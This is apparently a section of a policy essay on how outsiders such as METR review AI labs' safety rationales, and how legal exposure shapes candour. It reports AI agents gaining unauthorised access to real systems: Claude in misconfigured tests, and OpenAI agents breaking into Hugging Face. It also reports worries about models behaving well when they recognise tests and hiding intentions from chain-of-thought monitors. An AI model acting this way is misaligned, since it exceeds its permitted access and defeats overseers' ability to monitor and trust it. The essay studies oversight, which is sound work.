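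The same pattern appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which considered whether Opus 4.6 might secretly work against its makers. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its main concern was that the model might behave well because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there might be more. In its summary, METR (2026) added that it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident.

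Experience with a released model is good evidence, but nobody has it on release day. A reviewer advising on whether to launch Opus 4.6 would have had the company's argument and some test results. The public never uses a model that stays inside the company, such as the one Anthropic calls Model 2, so reviewers of those models will depend much more on what the company wrote. The weaknesses METR found in the survey would therefore matter more.

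The reviews also came late. METR published its first review of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4 five months after the model went on sale. By the time METR finished reviewing the February 2026 report, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR's criticisms could still improve the next survey, but they could not affect the decision the first one had supported.

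### A checklist and a changed answer

METR's most useful finding so far may have come from the 2025 pilot, when Anthropic first asked outsiders to examine its argument that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. Early on, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why.

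Several assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them, and monitors that read the reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

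To check Anthropic's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them and so could not simply repeat them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify some other information, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than to train earlier models.

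Both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine, mostly because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. Supporters of written rationales hope for this kind of improvement, but Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May and METR's review began in August. The exchange gave readers a better argument for the release after Anthropic had already made the decision, perhaps based on a weaker argument.

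METR recommended that Anthropic say which evidence was critical, meaning that its conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. That would make a reviewer's work much easier, because an outsider can find ten errors in an argument with dozens of claims and still not know whether any of them matters.

### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic to see confidential material, so Anthropic checked METR's reviews before publication. The terms changed as METR gained more access.

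| Review | What the reviewers saw | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 | Full report, an internal review, sample data, written answers, staff interviews | Check it for confidential information | No changes |
| April 2026: automated research | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, other supporting evidence | Redact it, or veto publication | No redactions |
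| October 2026: misalignment | The internal version of the Risk Report only | Redact it, or veto publication | No redactions; minor changes after its feedback |
| November 2026: speed of research | Test scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics, staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative |

Anthropic never used its veto on the reviews that METR published, but reviewers who know that a company can stop publication have a reason to soften their wording, and readers can't tell whether they did. METR wrote in April that it wanted future terms to cover only redactions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they had started work under the older terms and expected later reviews to have different ones.

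Those new terms came in the same month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They also have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis.

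Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders with deep access can read the secret material and publish reasoned conclusions. The company says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

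Reviewers can depend on a company without owning part of it. Anthropic chose the evaluators and could decline METR's individual requests during the November work. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, though METR's November verdict does not suggest that it did so.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger that AI agents used inside those companies might start running without permission. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, but any of them could withdraw without the public being told. Drug companies could once abandon trials quietly in a similar way, so readers saw only the remaining results. The pilot assessed the companies' risks more than any document they had written, so it cannot show whether the other three labs' rationales would have held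 up to the questions METR asked Anthropic.

### The public version and the private one

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains what METR found when it read the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

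The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the threshold depended on the figure of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

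Judges found the truth about the census question in a similar way, by comparing the public reason with internal papers. Anthropic handed over its papers voluntarily, and METR did not accuse it of inventing anything, but readers of the public report would still have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

Five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that declaration. Anthropic must have known the findings before publication, because it had to check METR's text for confidential information. But it had also warned investors, before the review appeared, that the threshold might be close.

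### Judging the evidence or trusting the reviewer

The redactions limited what anyone else could do with the November findings. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

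The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the headline conclusion that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers could check this mainly against one measure, an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. Brinsa reports that since October 2025 the index had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on about two, partly because of evidence that the public cannot see, so an outsider who preferred 1.3 would have no way to find out why METR disagreed.

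Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and as a way to protect trade secrets. The concern about speeding up others is a better reason than most, because a description of what speeds up AI research could itself make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided any particular cut. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

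In 2025, by contrast, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to its own report were small and struck a reasonable balance. METR thought one removed passage mattered to the argument and recommended a summary of it, and Anthropic added some of the detail to the public version. Such summaries are harder to provide when the secret is most of the evidence rather than a technical detail.

Before the November report, Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should not be in this position. She accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of having to trust evaluators' judgment. Otherwise nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, so a company could hire the friendly one, and other labs would learn less about which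 safety measures work. She also thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to "verify", so evaluators would do more good by producing new evidence.

Cotra's argument is more persuasive because she works at METR and is asking readers not to take her own employer's word. Her advice is much easier to follow in some areas than in others. For example, a company could publish nearly all the evidence about a badly worded staff survey without helping anyone build a better model.

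If evidence is too dangerous to publish, a company could let a second evaluator examine it and reach a verdict before reading METR's. Agreement between the two evaluators would be more useful than a longer redacted document, but it would not fully replace publication, since both might share the same blind spots.

### The eleven-month gap

Anthropic's August report also contains a correction that no reviewer had asked for. For eleven months, the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons had not been running on some of its contractors' traffic. The Next Web put the number of affected exchanges at 133 million. Anthropic therefore lowered its confidence in its February verdict.

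According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its ratings for two of its four kinds of risk, though neither rose above "low". These were misalignment and help with existing chemical and biological weapons. The change for weapons applied retroactively because of the gap in the filters. Anthropic kept automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

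Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous customers to be looking for a weapon, so a small change in the rating is plausible. The bigger worry is that the people who wrote the February rationale relied on a safeguard without knowing that it did not cover all the traffic.

Writing the February report did not reveal the gap. Even a careful argument from the design of the filters could be wrong, because nobody had checked whether the filters were running everywhere. The hospital's case for its pumps has the same weakness if nobody goes to the ward to check that the pumps are plugged in.

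The duty to write another report is a more likely cause of the disclosure. Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it could not honestly repeat the February verdict, and a report due every few months gave it a natural place to admit the mistake. Zvi, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, changed his mind after reading this one, noting that Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to. The report also covers a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which METR had asked about a year earlier. A company that cared only about its reputation would have left much of this out, so Anthropic's candour deserves some of the credit.

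There is clearer evidence that preparing for an outside check can uncover a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

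Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Assembling a complete set for an outsider exposed the gap in Anthropic's original search, without METR having to find the fourth incident or ask about it.

The fourth incident, a break-in during a test in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A month later, Anthropic published its argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR largely agreed in March, partly because the model had been public for weeks without a major incident. The break-in happened before the release, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it shows that an absence of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched thoroughly. In its 2025 review, METR had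 advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents if it wanted to argue that it had found none of concern.

### Boards and regulators

Company boards can see far more than the public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets the unredacted Risk Report and can request an outside review of it. Zvi wrote in August that the Trust had not requested one, and urged it to do so next time. This does not show that the trustees ignored the report, since Anthropic arranged the outside reviews itself and the trustees may have asked hard questions in private.

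A director can use a record of approvals to check what the board is told, as in one reported case at OpenAI. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, wrote in 2025 about a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which OpenAI's board discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Sam Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

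On this account, Toner only had to compare what the board had heard with what the safety board had recorded, which is much easier for a part-time director who is not an engineer than judging whether the additions were safe. The check worked because a separate body had made its own record and Toner asked to see it. A single long rationale written by the executives who wanted the release would have given her nothing to compare.

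California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office receive some reports privately, so governments could also see what companies remove from public documents. Outsiders can see little of what officials do with these reports, including whether anyone compares them with what the companies publish.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that the US Congress should demand the full version of METR's November report, by subpoena if necessary. Congress does not compete with Anthropic, so the company would find it harder to object that the details could help a rival, provided that officials kept them secret. Congress would also need staff who could judge the evidence, which METR's experience suggests is difficult even for specialists with months of access.

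Officials could start with easier checks. They could ask a lab for the public and private versions of the same rationale and compare the main conclusions, or ask who approved a release and what each person approved. They could also pick one safeguard from the rationale, such as the filters for biological weapons content, and ask the lab to show that it was running on all the traffic the rationale covered.

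## Does legal exposure make written reasons less candid?

METR read Anthropic's internal documents with the company's agreement, but someone who sues a company doesn't need its agreement. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant records before trial, in a stage called discovery. These records include drafts, emails and chat messages as well as finished reports, so a frank internal rationale can end up in front of a jury.

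The hospital pump's safety case listed the danger that its dose limit could kill a small child. If the manufacturer sold the pumps to a children's ward anyway and a child died, the family's lawyers could use that entry to show that the company knew. Without it, they could still argue that the company should have known, which is usually enough to win compensation for negligence. But punitive damages, which can be much larger, generally require proof that the company consciously disregarded a danger. The manufacturer's lawyer therefore has a reason to want the entry left out, though the hospital needs it. Some software designers kept quiet about weaknesses just to avoid a long design review, and an AI lab has far more to lose by recording a weakness.

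### What a company can keep from a court

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential messages in which a client asks for legal advice or a lawyer gives it, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let a drug company withhold what employees had told its lawyers about payments to foreign officials, but the government could still ask the employees what had happened. Copying a lawyer on an engineer's risk memo shouldn't make the memo secret. The company must also prove that the privilege applies, as the D.C. Superior Court noted in a case against Meta.

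The privilege does not apply if the client wanted the advice in order to commit or hide a crime or fraud. In the Meta case, the District of Columbia had sued over harm to teenagers' mental health and wanted documents about the company's own research. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to reduce the company's liability. She applied the exception and ruled that the privilege did not cover the documents. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

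Other judges have been more protective. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about its research on young users. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026), another federal ruling in June let Meta withhold messages from lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, but required it to hand over more versions of the deck. That is a sensible compromise, because a reader can compare the versions and see what was removed without reading the legal advice.

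The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) records that Washington's appeals court left Judge Williams's order in place in July, after finding no "clear and indisputable error". A safety researcher can't know in advance which of these courts will read a lawyer's edits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supported Meta, cites a 2023 guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". This kind of advice is evidently common, and much of it is harmless, such as telling engineers not to exaggerate or joke.

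### Google's disappearing chats

Besides careful wording, Google used an internal chat system that deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee turned the "history" setting on. After the game maker Epic sued over the Android app store in 2020, Google had a duty to preserve relevant evidence, but it let employees decide which chats to keep. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, a collection of extracts from court filings, quotes one employee's explanation: "We have history off so that we can speak (more) freely."

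Google also ran training called Communicate with Care. The Justice Department, which had brought its own case over Google's search business, accused the company of using it to teach staff to copy lawyers on sensitive emails and ask for advice so that the emails would look privileged.

In Epic's case against Google, Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve its chats. He wrote in his 2024 order that the trial also produced "even more troubling evidence" of employees, including the chief executive, improperly claiming privilege to keep messages secret. He found a widespread understanding in the company that staff should discuss sensitive topics in ways that left no record.

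Donato told the jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. They found against the company, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025). Judges in two government cases against Google also criticised its record-keeping. One of them, Judge Leonie Brinkema, wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she saw no need for a penalty because the government had won on the surviving evidence (Bloomberg Government, *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*).

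Google lost all three cases despite deleting the chats, but the direct punishment for the deletion was light, and nobody will ever know what the chats contained. A company in a closer case might reasonably conclude that deletion is worth the risk.

American law also leaves two wide gaps. First, a company usually has to start saving records only when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and before that it can delete messages on a routine schedule. Federal judges can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Second, a company has no general duty to write anything down, so employees who discuss a danger only in person have destroyed no evidence. A mandated rationale closes this second gap by requiring a written record, though a lab can still comply with a bland document and discuss its real concerns in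 person.

### How government protects frank advice

The deliberative process privilege lets a US agency withhold opinions and recommendations that staff wrote before a decision. It applies to both document requests and lawsuits, though it is less absolute in lawsuits. It doesn't cover the reasons the agency finally adopts. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 1975, reasoning that the public has a strong interest in why an agency acted but little need to see the advice it rejected.

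The usual argument for the privilege is that advisers will hold back if they expect outsiders to read their words. In 1974, when the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, it accepted that people who expect this "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

The Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to publish transcripts of its interest rate committee's meetings after five years provided an unusually good test of whether disclosure makes people less candid. Until then, many members had not known that staff kept the transcripts. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the change. In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the same transcripts by computer and found that less experienced members conformed more, but also covered more topics and used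 more figures when discussing the economy. By their measure of who influenced later discussion, better preparation outweighed the loss of candour.

Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover studied British central government after the Freedom of Information Act and reported in 2010 that they found little evidence of officials writing less. They relied heavily on interviews, and officials may not admit to avoiding written records or notice that they do it. The Fed evidence is stronger because Meade, Hansen and their colleagues could compare what people said before and after the change. Even so, a Fed transcript that appears five years later threatens a central banker's reputation, whereas a lab's memo might help someone win a lawsuit within a year.

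An AI lab could publish the reasons it adopts and keep internal advice private, as the government does. That would protect a safety researcher who argued unsuccessfully against a release. But the same rule would also have kept private much of the paperwork that showed that the stated reason for the census question was contrived.

### Should companies have a similar protection?

Companies have asked American courts for a privilege covering self-critical analysis, their own candid reviews of what went wrong or could go wrong. In 1970, a judge in Washington refused to make a hospital hand over minutes of meetings where doctors reviewed the care of a patient who had died. He thought doctors would stop criticising one another if their words could appear in a malpractice suit.

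Most courts since then have been reluctant to extend the idea. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to protect professors' confidential reviews of a colleague who alleged discrimination. The justices doubted that the risk of disclosure would stop honest reviewers from being candid, and thought Congress should decide whether to create that protection. Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises*, a federal appeals court ordered a cruise company to give an injured sailor the minutes of its safety committee. The court reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and the resulting lawsuits.

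That reasoning is fair for cruise ships, where accidents are common enough to be expensive. It is weaker for a lab worried about a rare catastrophe, since a bad safety review might go years without costing the lab money. But the injured sailor's argument applies to both. A company's own records are often the only evidence of what it knew, and a broad privilege would protect reckless companies as well as conscientious ones.

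Legislatures have been more willing to create narrow protections, which work in different ways:

| Protection | What it covers | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critical analysis privilege, where courts accept it | A company's internal review | The underlying facts |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Reports that hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organisations | Ordinary medical records |
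| Federal law on transport accidents | Use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages | The published reports, for everyone to read, and evidence that litigants gather themselves |

The accident rule suits published rationales best because it hides nothing from the public. A legislature could bar people from using a lab's rationale in suits for damages but let regulators use it to punish false statements. However, unlike the safety board, a lab would be writing about its own conduct and could gain from the immunity. The law would need to leave the lab's test results, logs and messages open to discovery.

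### Penalties for false statements and missing documents

California has adopted only part of this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts labs' summaries of the risks of internal use from the state's open records law, but it does not shield those summaries, or the assessments behind them, from discovery in a lawsuit.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a breach of the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.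 *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November share sale, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.002% of what it raised.

European penalties are much larger. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. Grounds include withholding documents that the Commission has requested and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. Routing messages through staff lawyers may also help less in Europe, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that privilege does not cover in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition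 investigations. The court has not decided whether the same applies under the AI Act.

Penalties for breaking a framework could make frameworks vaguer. The attorney general would have an easier case against a lab that promised to stop at a specific test result and continued anyway than against one that promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports an early dispute of this kind, over the release that led OpenAI to call its own wording ambiguous.

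SB 53 also gives developers a reason to keep good records, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that wrongly assured the public that a model could not break into a defended network would need to show what it knew at the time. The natural evidence would be a rationale written at that time that recorded the test results and the doubts. Redactions don't remove this evidence, since the Act requires labs to keep the unredacted information for five years.

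### The lawsuits of 2026

The largest test so far is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its internal policies and continued "even in the face of evidence that its cybersecurity safeguards were insufficient". OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

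No court has ruled on these allegations, and proving them will depend heavily on internal records. California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If the internal records show that staff warned of an escape and managers ignored them, they will support the state's case. If they show that managers weighed the risk and had good reasons to trust the test environment, they may be OpenAI's best defence. If no such records exist, OpenAI will have trouble explaining the basis for its assurances.

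Other plaintiffs also rely on what the companies knew. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its attorney general accused the company of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises their claim as "knowingly" building technology that could cause a catastrophe. Publishing frank risk assessments makes it easier for plaintiffs to prove that a lab acted knowingly.

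In a letter dated 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in at least 15 other states told OpenAI to preserve records about the Hugging Face attack. The letter covers safety policies and testing procedures and warns of court sanctions, the news site Forkast reports. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026) defines a communication as any expression of ideas "regardless of form, format, or kind", so it would be hard to argue that chats don't count.

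### When silence is the greater risk

A missing record can also persuade a court that nobody was paying attention. After three people died in 2015 from eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria, a shareholder sued the company's directors for failing to oversee food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have a personal reason to want minutes that show them asking about safety. However, a few routine entries might satisfy a court without showing that anyone thought hard.

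Companies have a stronger incentive to disclose when they sell shares. US investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a share offering document without proving that the company meant to mislead. Anthropic was subject to this rule when it warned investors about automated research. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that it also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Securities lawyers tend to favour listing every danger, because investors can't easily complain about a risk the company told them about, but this can bury an important warning among dozens of routine ones.

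So labs can be liable for misleading assurances, which encourages disclosure, and for knowing about a danger, which encourages silence. It is not known which has more effect on AI labs' rationales. Outsiders have no collection of internal memos from before and after the 2026 lawsuits to compare. Courts have criticised Google and Meta, which both build frontier models, but those cases concerned app stores, search, advertising and social media. Nobody has shown that the companies' AI safety staff behave the same way. Anthropic's August Risk Report was franker than its February one even as lawsuits against the industry multiplied, but it is one company's public document and doesn't show whether staff have become less candid when they write to one another.

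Trials may eventually make some internal records public, as they did for Google. Researchers could then check whether OpenAI's staff recorded fewer doubts after the August letter, much as economists compared the Fed's meetings before and after 1993. The records would be a biased sample, since lawyers choose exhibits to win cases, and staff who had stopped writing would be missing from them.
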